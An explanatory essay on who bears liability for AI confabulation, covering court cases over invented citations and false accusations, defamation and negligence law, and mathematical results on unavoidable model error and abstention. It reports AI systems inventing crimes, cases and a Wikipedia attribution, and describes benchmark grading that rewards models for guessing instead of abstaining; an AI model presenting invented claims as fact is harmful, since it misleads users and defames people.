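# Who answers for AI confabulation when some error cannot be eliminated

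## What AI confabulation is and which legal rules it meets

AI confabulation occurs when an AI model presents false or invented statements as fact. It is more commonly called "hallucination", but NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US government's standards institute, prefers "confabulation" and notes the objection that "hallucination" attributes a human trait to software. These errors have reached the courts mainly through people suing over false statements about themselves and lawyers citing nonexistent cases in court filings. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by October 2026.

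Such errors nearly ended up in a judicial order in an American insurance dispute, according to Michael Wilner, the retired judge who discovered them. In April 2025 Jacqueline Lacey and her insurer, State Farm, were arguing over which internal documents the insurer could withhold. The federal court had appointed Wilner as special master to handle that part of the case, and each side sent Wilner a supplemental brief. According to the sanctions order from C.D. Cal. (2025), the federal trial court for the Central District of California, about nine of the 27 legal citations in Lacey's ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the authorities did not exist. The brief also quoted a passage from *National Steel Products*, a real California decision of 1985, that strongly supported Lacey's position but does not appear in the decision. Wilner "was persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by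 the authorities, looked them up to learn more, and found that they did not exist.

The bad research came from an outline by Trent Copeland, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George. In a declaration quoted by the ABA Journal, Copeland admitted that the outline relied in part on CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. He sent it to colleagues at a second firm, K&L Gates, without telling them he had used these tools. They did not ask, and apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. When Wilner wrote that he could not confirm two of the citations, K&L Gates removed those two and resubmitted the brief with half a dozen AI errors still in it.

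Four parties might bear the loss from an error like this. The developer is the company that builds an AI model or offers it to the public, as Google does with Gemini. The deployer is a business that uses an AI model, its own or someone else's, to serve its customers, as Thomson Reuters does when it sells CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision to law firms. The professional user relies on the output in work for other people, as the lawyers did here. A lawyer or party who signs a court filing, the signer, answers to the court for what is in it. The person harmed is whoever the error leaves worse off, and that person may never have used the software.

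Wilner ordered the two law firms, but not the companies behind the tools, to pay $31,100. Of that, $26,100 covered the special master's fees for dealing with the problem and $5,000 went toward State Farm's legal fees. State Farm's lawyers had put those fees at nearly $25,000, so the insurer bore most of them. Wilner also struck Lacey's briefs and denied her motion for the documents she wanted, although he said she was "clearly not at fault".

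Lacey had lawyers she could hold to account, but the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac had no dealings with anyone in the chain. The broadcaster CKOM reported that a First Nation north of Halifax confronted him with a Google AI summary that called him a sex offender, then canceled one of his concerts. The First Nation later apologized publicly. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that he ended the suit on July 29, 2026.

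### How an invented statement comes to look true

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. NIST calls confabulation a natural result of this design because the output approximates the statistical patterns of the training data, and a statistically likely sentence can be false.

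Invented legal citations are hard to spot because citations have a fixed form: two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on many thousands of them can fill in that form token by token, whether or not the case exists. It can invent quotations in much the same way, because judges write about a subject like privilege in a recognizable style. Wilner observed that the invented material in Lacey's brief was not far off as an account of the law, though the firms got no credit for that. Since the same process produces true and invented sentences, grammar and tone do little to help a reader tell them apart. NIST adds that a model may supply invented citations or reasoning to support a wrong answer, which can make people trust it more.

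Some products first search the web or a database and put the results in the prompt. The model still writes its answer by prediction and can depart from those results. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary claiming that US regulators rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article reported that they approved it in 2019. Anyone with the article can catch that mistake by reading it. An invented court case takes more work to catch, because the checker has to become confident that no such case exists.

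Confabulation differs from lying because token prediction can produce a false sentence without any belief that it is false or any intention that the hearer accept it. Legal rules that depend on a state of mind are therefore hard to apply. A court applying them to a company has to look at what the people who built and ran the model knew.

Confabulation also differs from repeating a false source. If a search engine reproduces a newspaper's error, the person harmed can seek a correction from the newspaper or sue it, but a confabulation may have no earlier author. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. If that is right, Google's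 system invented both the accusation and the support for it. MacIsaac's case falls somewhere between invention and repetition, because the summary attached convictions to him that, according to Godin in *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation*, belonged to another man, from Newfoundland.

In the United States, the origin of a statement can decide a case, because a federal statute known as Section 230 shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided. A company that invokes Section 230 for an AI answer has to explain who else provided the information in it.

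### Negligence, strict liability and the duty to verify

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites an 1837 English case in which a man was liable for a dangerous haystack because he had ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. The court asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done, regardless of the man's own opinion of the risk. An error alone proves little under this standard, so someone suing a developer has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken and did not, such as a filter on accusations of crime.

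Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how careful the defendant was. Under this rule, a bottling company must pay for the injury when one bottle in a million bursts in a customer's hand, even if no inspection could have found the flaw.

American product law is less strict than this suggests. Dickinson explains that liability without proof of fault still applies to manufacturing defects, but the rules for design defects have drifted toward negligence, so the injured person must show a reasonable alternative design. Confabulation fits this scheme awkwardly. The false answer usually comes from a model that is working as its developer built it, which suggests a design defect. If every available design makes some errors, the claimant cannot offer an error-free alternative, but a design that makes fewer errors might be enough.

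The duty to verify is an obligation to check AI output against its sources before relying on it or filing it. For example, a lawyer can open every cited case in a legal database before signing a brief. In US federal courts, the duty comes from Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to all legal research. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that its legal contentions have a basis in existing law, to the best of the lawyer's belief after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". The rule requires care, much as negligence law does, but it requires it of the person who uses the output. That person's obligation is the same whether a chatbot or a junior colleague made the mistake.

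People can encounter AI confabulation without meaning to use a chatbot. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes an English prosecutor who decided to continue a case against a boy over something he allegedly did at age 11. Her written record of the decision cited a nonexistent judgment three times, and the boy's lawyers found the error. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the mistake had not changed the outcome.

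A similar failure occurred in police work in October 2025, when West Midlands Police gave a local safety group a report on the risks of admitting fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv to a match in Birmingham. The report mentioned a 2023 match against West Ham United that never took place. The chief constable at first denied that the force had used AI, then admitted that the fictitious match came from Microsoft's Copilot, as Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reported. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, found that the force had not properly validated the material it relied on. According to Cooke's chronology, the safety group originally recommended excluding the club's fans eight days before the date of the report. The chronology therefore does not support attributing that original advice to the AI error, as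 Computing's headline did for the ban.

### Defamation and its standards of fault

MacIsaac and Keene both relied on defamation law, which lets a person sue over damage to reputation. Broadly, the claimant must show a false and damaging statement of fact, its publication to at least one other person, fault by the defendant, and harm.

Defamation does not require a human author. Dickinson cites a 1983 Georgia case in which a telephone directory printed a car repair shop's slogan as "Get it in rear" instead of "Get it in gear", a misprint that could still be libel. Drawing on the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson argues that a developer should be liable if a defective design led to the false statement, or if the developer learned of the statement, had a chance to correct it and kept publishing it. Liability can then depend largely on notice, meaning a complaint to the developer about a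 specific false output. Dickinson makes this argument to oppose new statutes written for AI, but one can accept the account of defamation without accepting that existing law is enough.

Defamation was once a strict-liability wrong, but modern American law requires fault, and the degree depends largely on who is suing. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence about whether the statement was true. A public official or public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Actual malice does not require spite. The Supreme Court adopted this standard for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) so that fear of lawsuits over honest mistakes would not deter criticism of government, and later extended it to other public figures. If a chatbot invents the same bribery story about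 a senator and a little-known shopkeeper, the senator will generally have to prove a greater degree of fault than the shopkeeper.

It is harder still because the developer's employees don't normally read an answer before the user does, so there may be nobody who knew that a particular sentence was false. Claimants have had to find new ways to prove their claims. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) calls the theory of actual malice in the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google "sensational".

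The rules on harm vary too. American courts can presume harm from some accusations, including those of serious crimes, and Keene has pleaded his case on that basis. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation. The media-law blog Inforrm points out that this may be hard to prove when a chatbot gives a false answer to a single user who does not believe it.

### Disclaimers, disclosure and the question of who pays

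A disclaimer is a developer's warning to users that outputs may be wrong. It can protect the developer. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case, the court gave weight to the repeated warnings a journalist had seen while using ChatGPT. Inforrm doubts that such warnings will always carry as much weight, since people may come to treat AI answers as authoritative despite them. A disclaimer also warns only the user and does nothing for the person the false answer is about.

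Disclosure is a professional's statement to a court, client or reader that AI was used in the work, so that the recipient knows to check it more carefully. If Copeland had told K&L Gates where the outline came from, the lawyers there would have had a reason to check it, and Wilner treated the failure to tell them as a separate fault. But disclosure cannot replace verification, because a judge who is told about the AI use still has to deal with any invented case in the filing.

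Researchers have proved that, under stated conditions, some AI error is unavoidable. If errors will occur however careful the developer is, should the law excuse them, require compensation for them, or require someone else to catch them? Courts have so far disagreed. OpenAI won in Georgia, but Google was ordered to defend Starbuck's defamation suit (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Google also lost in Munich over summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (So, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

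In Lacey's case, excusing the error would have left the loss with her and State Farm. Charging for it would have made a developer or deployer pay, and that company could have spread the cost across its customers. Wilner instead held the lawyers to their duty to check, which they were well placed to do because they had a legal database and a professional obligation to use it. In MacIsaac's case, there was no such person between the software and its reader. Outside Google, only the concert's organizers, who had typed his name into a search engine, were in a position to catch the error before it did damage.

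## What the proofs say about unavoidable error

Researchers have proved versions of the claims that a model will make some error somewhere and that its error rate cannot fall below a certain level, but under conditions that leave out a good deal of what developers do. A company sued over a false AI answer could argue from these proofs that such errors are unavoidable. The claim that would help its defense most is that nobody could have prevented the particular error in the lawsuit, and no theorem establishes that.

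### A question that the model gets wrong

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) contains the broadest result on unavoidable error. It proves that for every language model a computer can run, there is a possible set of true answers that the model fails to match, however long it trains.

The proofs describe a model as a computable function, a program that takes in any string of text and always finishes by returning a string. The truth is also a function, which gives every question a single correct answer. The model trains on correct question-and-answer pairs, as many as its developer likes. It counts as confabulating if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

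The proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It puts every possible question in a numbered list and defines the true answer to question 0 as something other than the untrained model's answer. After the model trains on that question and its true answer, the true answer to question 1 is set to differ from the answer the model now gives. The same steps repeat down the list, so at every stage the model is wrong about at least the next question. The procedure isn't circular, because each stage has trained only on questions whose true answers are already set.

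A small change to the argument gives the model infinitely many errors. Each question's true answer now differs from the answers the model gives at that stage of training and at every earlier one. A model that stops training at stage 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it. Xu and colleagues extend the argument to any list of models that a program could generate, which by their account includes every existing language model. They also conclude that no model can remove all its errors by checking its own work.

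The proof starts with a model and then constructs a world whose correct answers differ from the model's, so it does not show that every model gets something wrong about the actual world. The constructed world's correct answers are also computable, since anyone can work them out by running the model and changing its answers. Some other program would therefore answer every question in that world correctly.

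Xu and colleagues identify real tasks that current models fail at. One is listing every string of 100 characters over a two-letter alphabet, which would require a model to write out about 10^30 strings. Another is deciding whether one statement of first-order logic follows from another, which no program can do in every case. The question of whether Ashley MacIsaac has a criminal record is not hard in either of these ways.

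The theorem also has exceptions that matter for commercial products. It does not apply to a model that draws on an outside source, such as a database or a search engine, because the model then has information about the truth beyond its training pairs. A model that declines to answer every question also avoids error.

The philosophical objections go further. In *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, Bowen Xu (2025) points out that real inputs and outputs have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and enough data and computing power could in theory cover them all. He also rejects the assumption that each question has one correct answer, because most questions have many acceptable answers, and "I don't know" differs from the true answer but isn't false.

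### A minimum rate for facts seen once

Diagonalization shows that errors exist but not how often they occur. A model that erred once in a trillion conversations would still satisfy the theorem. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a lower bound on the error rate of calibrated models.

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern can predict. One of their examples is a sentence saying that a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A model can learn the rule for comparing two numbers and apply it to numbers it hasn't seen, but it can't work out what Wilkins ate from what a million other people had for lunch. They assume ideal training data, with no false statements and at most one fact per document, and a model that writes without a prompt.

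The proofs also assume that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if statements to which it gives a certain probability appear, on average, about that often in the kind of text it trained on.

Suppose the training data consist of 1,000 statements. Forty well-known facts appear 20 times each, which accounts for 800 statements. Each of the other 200, or 20% of the data, gives a fact that appears only once. If someone reads all 1,000 statements in random order, the last one will give a new fact only if it is one of those 200, and the chance of that is 20%. By the same reasoning, the next statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of giving a fact that is missing from the training data. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

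A calibrated model has to reflect that share, so about 20% of its output consists of statements that are absent from its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true absent statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false. For example, only one account of Wilkins's lunch is true, but changing the dish, restaurant or day produces many false ones. Nearly all of that 20% is therefore false, so the model confabulates in about one output out of five.

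To turn this reasoning into a theorem, Kalai and Vempala subtract some margins. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

confabulation rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − (miscalibration) − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of training documents. This form also requires that unseen statements be, on average, equally likely to be true. With only 1,000 documents, 7/√n is about 0.22, which wipes out the floor of 0.20. With 100 million documents, it is 0.0007. If falsehoods outnumber facts by a million to one, the floor for a perfectly calibrated model is then 0.20 − 0.0003 − 0.0007, or 19.9%. If the model's miscalibration is 0.15, the floor drops to 4.9%.

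Because of the miscalibration term, the theorem allows a less calibrated model to confabulate less. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as proof that confabulation is inevitable, because developers routinely adjust models after the initial training in ways that reduce both confabulation and calibration.

Kalai and Vempala's account of citations bears on the invented cases in Jacqueline Lacey's brief. Authors and universities advertise their publications, so most titles appear many times in the training data, in reference lists, indexes and CVs. Few appear only once, so Kalai and Vempala find "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". The same is probably true of published judgments that later courts cite, though less so of obscure orders. Invented citations need another explanation, such as a model too small to store every title. A model that consults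 a database as it writes can avoid many of them. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason why a model must add false facts when it summarizes a document, since a check against the document could catch them.

Das and Srivastava (2026) proved in *Innovation* that giving up calibration is not enough for a model to escape the floor. Their result depends on how often a model innovates, meaning that it produces statements absent from its training data. A model that innovates at all will, with high probability, produce some false statements, and more training data alone will not prevent this. The floor does not apply to a model that only repeats its training data.

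Their proof depends heavily on assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In this framework, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data could have produced, regardless of its meaning. This is reasonable for birthdays and lunches but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out true statements it has never seen.

### Telling valid statements from invalid ones

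In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the lower bound to errors of all kinds. They argue that producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them, so a model that would do badly at recognizing them must also produce errors. Three of the four authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source of the training data and half are random picks from all the plausible false ones. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error. Any language model can serve as the labeler: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues proved that

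err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of test items the model mislabels ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probability the model gives to all the statements above the threshold and the probability the training source gives to the same statements.

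A model can fail the test by accepting false statements or by rejecting valid ones. It accepts a false statement only if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, so a model that accepts many false statements also produces them often. If much of the source's text consists of statements that the model puts at or below this threshold, a nearly calibrated model must produce such statements at the same rate, to within δ. Valid statements at or below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are |V| valid statements and each of these has a probability of 1/|E| or less. The rest of the output at or below the threshold is false. Adding the two kinds of failure gives the inequality, which has a factor of 2 because valid and false items each make up half of the test.

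Suppose a model mislabels 10% of the items, false statements outnumber valid ones by 100 to one, and δ is 0.02. Then at least 17% of the model's output is false (0.20 − 0.01 − 0.02 = 0.17).

The new method also gives a more useful error floor for facts seen once. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, too few for the 2023 formula, which subtracts 300/364, or more than 0.8, and leaves nothing. Kalai and colleagues reduce that term to 2/364. If 20% of 100 million training examples are birthdays seen once, their version gives a perfectly calibrated model a floor of about 18%. As an illustration, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

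A better design can remove the causes of some errors. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and found one.

The floor also applies only to calibrated models. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text, pushes δ toward zero, because a simple rescaling of probabilities could improve the predictions of a model with a large δ. Post-training then turns this base model into a chatbot and can undo the calibration. OpenAI's plots show that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, and less well calibrated after it.

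Kalai and colleagues therefore describe confabulations as "inevitable only for base models". Their counterexample to broader claims is a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. The lawsuits so far are about chatbots and search summaries, which are finished products, not base models.

### When an answer is worth the risk

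Finished products still confabulate, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on the tests that developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a model with a 5% chance of being right gains 0.05 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Developers who train for high scores are therefore training their models to answer even when the answer is probably wrong.

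The researchers propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the probability that an answer is right is p, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Both sides contain −pt, so the condition reduces to p > t, which means answering is worthwhile only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

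With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. At 95% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50, so the model should answer. At 80%, it is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.00, so the model should abstain. At exactly 90%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where wrong answers lose no points, so the model should answer whenever it has any chance of being right.

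The value of t expresses how many wrong answers someone will accept for the sake of the right ones, and mathematics does not fix it. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm, but they consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. That is a reasonable worry about a general benchmark, but a developer could still require more confidence for its product's claims that a named person committed a crime than for birthdays.

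### How small the probability can get

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that diagonalization produces infinitely many errors, but they prove that the total probability of those errors can be made as close to zero as one likes.

A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still rarely give a wrong answer, because those questions can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the 20th is wrong about infinitely many, but users will ask one of them only about once in a million questions.

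The proof relies on an impractical program that memorizes question-and-answer pairs and repeats the stored answer when a question recurs. With enough data, it will have stored nearly every short question that people ask, and very long questions are rare. The proof assumes that the training answers are correct and that the training questions come from the same distribution as the later ones. The program can need an enormous amount of data. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10^28 possible strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are only trying to rebut the practical reading of the diagonal argument.

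They conclude that when confabulation causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not an innate inevitability. This shifts attention to developers' choices, but it does not show that a developer could have chosen better, because the theorem establishes that a good enough combination of data and algorithm exists "regardless of whether it is realistically preparable".

Bowen Xu replies that the guarantee holds only while the world resembles the training data. He distinguishes false memorization, in which a model contradicts something in its training data, from false generalization, in which it wrongly extends past patterns to a new case. Developers can in principle correct false memorization, but he considers false generalization inevitable for any system that meets new situations, including people. Screening the output with a second model would help only partly, because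 that model must generalize too.

For a lawsuit, Bowen Xu's distinction may be more useful than the theorems. If a model contradicts reliable sources that were in its training data, the developer could, at least in principle, have corrected the error. But his argument about false generalization is again about errors as a class, so it does not show that any particular error had to reach a reader.

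### What abstention costs

A model that abstains on everything makes no errors but is useless, so the practical question is how much a model can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, shows that there are sets of yes-or-no questions, all with definite answers, for which no program can answer every question in the set without ever being wrong.

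A textbook construction shows how this can happen. Some computer programs print YES when given their own text as input, some print NO, and some do neither. Suppose a system F always responds when asked whether a given program prints YES in this situation, though it may abstain. We can then write a program D that asks F this question about whatever text D receives. D prints NO if F answers yes, and YES if F answers no or abstains.

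When D runs on its own text, the question for F is whether D will print YES. If F answers yes, D prints NO. If F answers no, D prints YES. Both answers are wrong, so F can avoid an error only by abstaining. D then prints YES, which anyone could find out by running D, but F could not give that answer.

Imamura applies the same idea to mathematics. In a sufficiently rich formal theory, no program that always responds can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one. This limit does not apply to simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, where an algorithm can settle every question. Nor does it apply to any finite list of questions, because a table can hold all the answers. Such a table could settle whether a given citation matches a published American judgment, so the result does not excuse an invented case. Imamura also states that the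 result does not estimate how often real models err.

The usual drawbacks of abstention are commercial. A chatbot that often declines to answer is less useful, and Imamura cites experiments in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to admissions of ignorance. A developer who sets a high threshold for answering may lose customers to one who sets a lower threshold.

### Error and abstention rates in late 2026

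Current models differ widely in how they make this trade. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of difficult factual questions in fields including law, health and business. In results from about the start of November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68% of all questions right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

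Artificial Analysis calculates that rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly right or declined to answer. A rate of 4% means that Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it did not get right, not that 4% of all its answers were wrong.

Right answers raise the benchmark's net score, wrong answers lower it and abstentions leave it unchanged. A score of 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the published figures are enough to work out how two of the leading models behaved. The last column applies the 9-point penalty for t = 0.9.

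| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | −130 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 54 | about 17 |

Fable answered more questions correctly and would score higher under right-or-wrong grading. Carbon gave about a fifth as many wrong answers, but also roughly nine fewer right answers per 100 questions. Neither model was given a 90% threshold, so the last column illustrates the stakes and is not a fair comparison. But the difference is large for someone deciding whether to rely on an unchecked answer.

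A model's rate of wrong answers depends on more than how much it knows. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Claude Fable 5 was the most accurate model on the same benchmark when it was released, but it ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it did not know the right one, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release.

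The balance can also shift between versions of one company's model. According to Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to sources. The newer version gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Models have improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the top score was only slightly above 0. A year later it was 54, on a version without the questions that had become too easy.

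Error rates also depend on whether one counts claims or responses. Aigazine reported that 0.8% of claims from GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error, on prompts that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. A long response gives a model many chances to be wrong. A lawyer or court given an "error rate" should ask whether it refers to claims, answers or whole documents. None of these figures measures legal research tools, which look up cases before they answer and have their own error rates.

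### From a rate to a particular error

If a model gets a finite list of questions wrong, developers can store the correct answers in a table that the software checks before it consults the model. The new program is right about everything on the list. The theorem of Xu and colleagues still holds for it, because infinitely many other errors remain. Diagonalization therefore does not show that any particular error is unavoidable.

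A developer could object that it cannot write the table in advance because it does not know which questions the model will get wrong. The objection is good, but it concerns foresight and cost, which negligence law ordinarily considers. It is weaker for some errors than for others. A developer can foresee that its model will sometimes accuse real people of crimes, and it can require a source for every such accusation without predicting who will be accused. Once it has been notified of a specific false output, it knows which entry to add to the table.

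The minimum error rates likewise do not show that any particular error was unavoidable. Suppose a base model produces 1,000 statements, of which 200 are false, and one of the 200 accuses a man of a sex offense. A filter that withholds accusations without a source would stop that one and leave the other 199. The proof's minimum applies to the output of the calibrated base model, and the filter does not change that model. Similarly, it may be certain that collisions will occur on a city's roads next year, but this does not show that a particular driver was unable to brake.

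There is some direct evidence that models could avoid part of their errors. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave ten small open models a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model produced its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention.

In every model, the comparison separated the two kinds of question better than chance, so the model carried information about which questions it could not answer. The models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% to 41%. The researchers then trained a small additional program on the parts of each model that most affected the decision. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

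So for some wrong answers, the model already contained the information it needed to abstain. The experiments do not show this for any answer at issue in a lawsuit. The main ones used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and many of their questions had no answer, whereas someone could have looked up MacIsaac's record.

To show that a particular error was unavoidable, a developer would need evidence about its own product. The evidence would have to show that no filter, search, higher threshold or human check available at the time would have stopped the false statement without an unreasonable burden, counting the correct answers that users would have lost. Some errors may pass that test. The claimant would still have to point to a precaution or a better design that the developer could have used.

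The argument from unavoidability is weaker still for people who use the output. Unavoidable errors in a model's output don't have to reach a court. Even if nobody could have stopped the software from inventing cases for Lacey's brief, the lawyers at either firm could have found the invented cases by looking up its 27 citations.

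## Walters v. OpenAI: when knowing that errors will happen is not negligence

In May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit brought by the radio host Mark Walters over an accusation that ChatGPT had invented. She held, among other things, that a developer is not negligent merely because it releases a model that it knows will make mistakes. Walters offered no evidence of what OpenAI should have done differently. The ruling therefore leaves open a negligence claim by someone who can identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken.

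### A summary of a document that ChatGPT could not open

On May 3, 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edited the gun-rights website AmmoLand.com and sat on the foundation's board, received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reviews his chat logs.

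Riehl first pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarized them accurately. He then opened a new chat, pasted in the link and asked for a list of the accusations. The version he was using, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet connection and replied that it could not read documents. Riehl entered the link again with no other text, and ChatGPT produced a summary in which an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer had embezzled the foundation's money. When he asked "can you read this" and entered the link once more, the answer named the officer as Mark Walters. According to Walters's *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), ChatGPT eventually supplied the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that does not exist.

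Walters had been Riehl's friend for more than a decade. He had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzling from it. Riehl searched online for the accusation without success and found that the case number belonged to an unrelated case. He then phoned Alan Gottlieb, the foundation's head, who told him that the story was "completely made up". This took about an hour and a half, and Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each typed the same prompts, but the accusation did not reappear.

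Walters sued in June 2023. Judge Cason refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. Her order, Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, contains no reasons. After both sides gathered evidence, OpenAI asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the important facts are not genuinely disputed. Cason granted it on three independent grounds: the output did not communicate facts about Walters, he had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not recover any damages.

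Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* adds a fourth ground, that nobody had published the accusation. That looks like a mistake, because publication requires only one recipient, and Riehl was that person. OpenAI argued that software errors are not publications under Georgia law, but only in a footnote, where it told the court it need not decide the point.

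### What a warned reader would believe

In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if someone could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason asked how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. Riehl had agreed to terms of use warning that answers might be wrong about real people, and a similar warning appeared below the text box throughout the chat. ChatGPT's replies had stated that it could not open the link and that its knowledge ended in September 2021, well before the lawsuit. Riehl also had the real complaint, and he knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional" answers.

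Riehl's testimony was less clear-cut than this suggests. Walters quoted him calling the accusation "very convincing" and saying that at one point he was "clearly suspecting Mark Walters". Riehl had asked his business partner what to do. The partner agreed that the story could be true and advised him to check with Gottlieb. OpenAI acknowledged that Riehl might have suspected there was a different lawsuit against Walters, but argued that no reasonable user would have read the output that way.

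Cason agreed with OpenAI. Yet Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her as writing that a reasonable user like Riehl would not have believed the output "without attempting to verify it". This finding is weaker than it first appears, because someone who tries to verify an accusation has understood it as a factual claim that might be true. An employer who hears such a claim may drop a job applicant without checking it.

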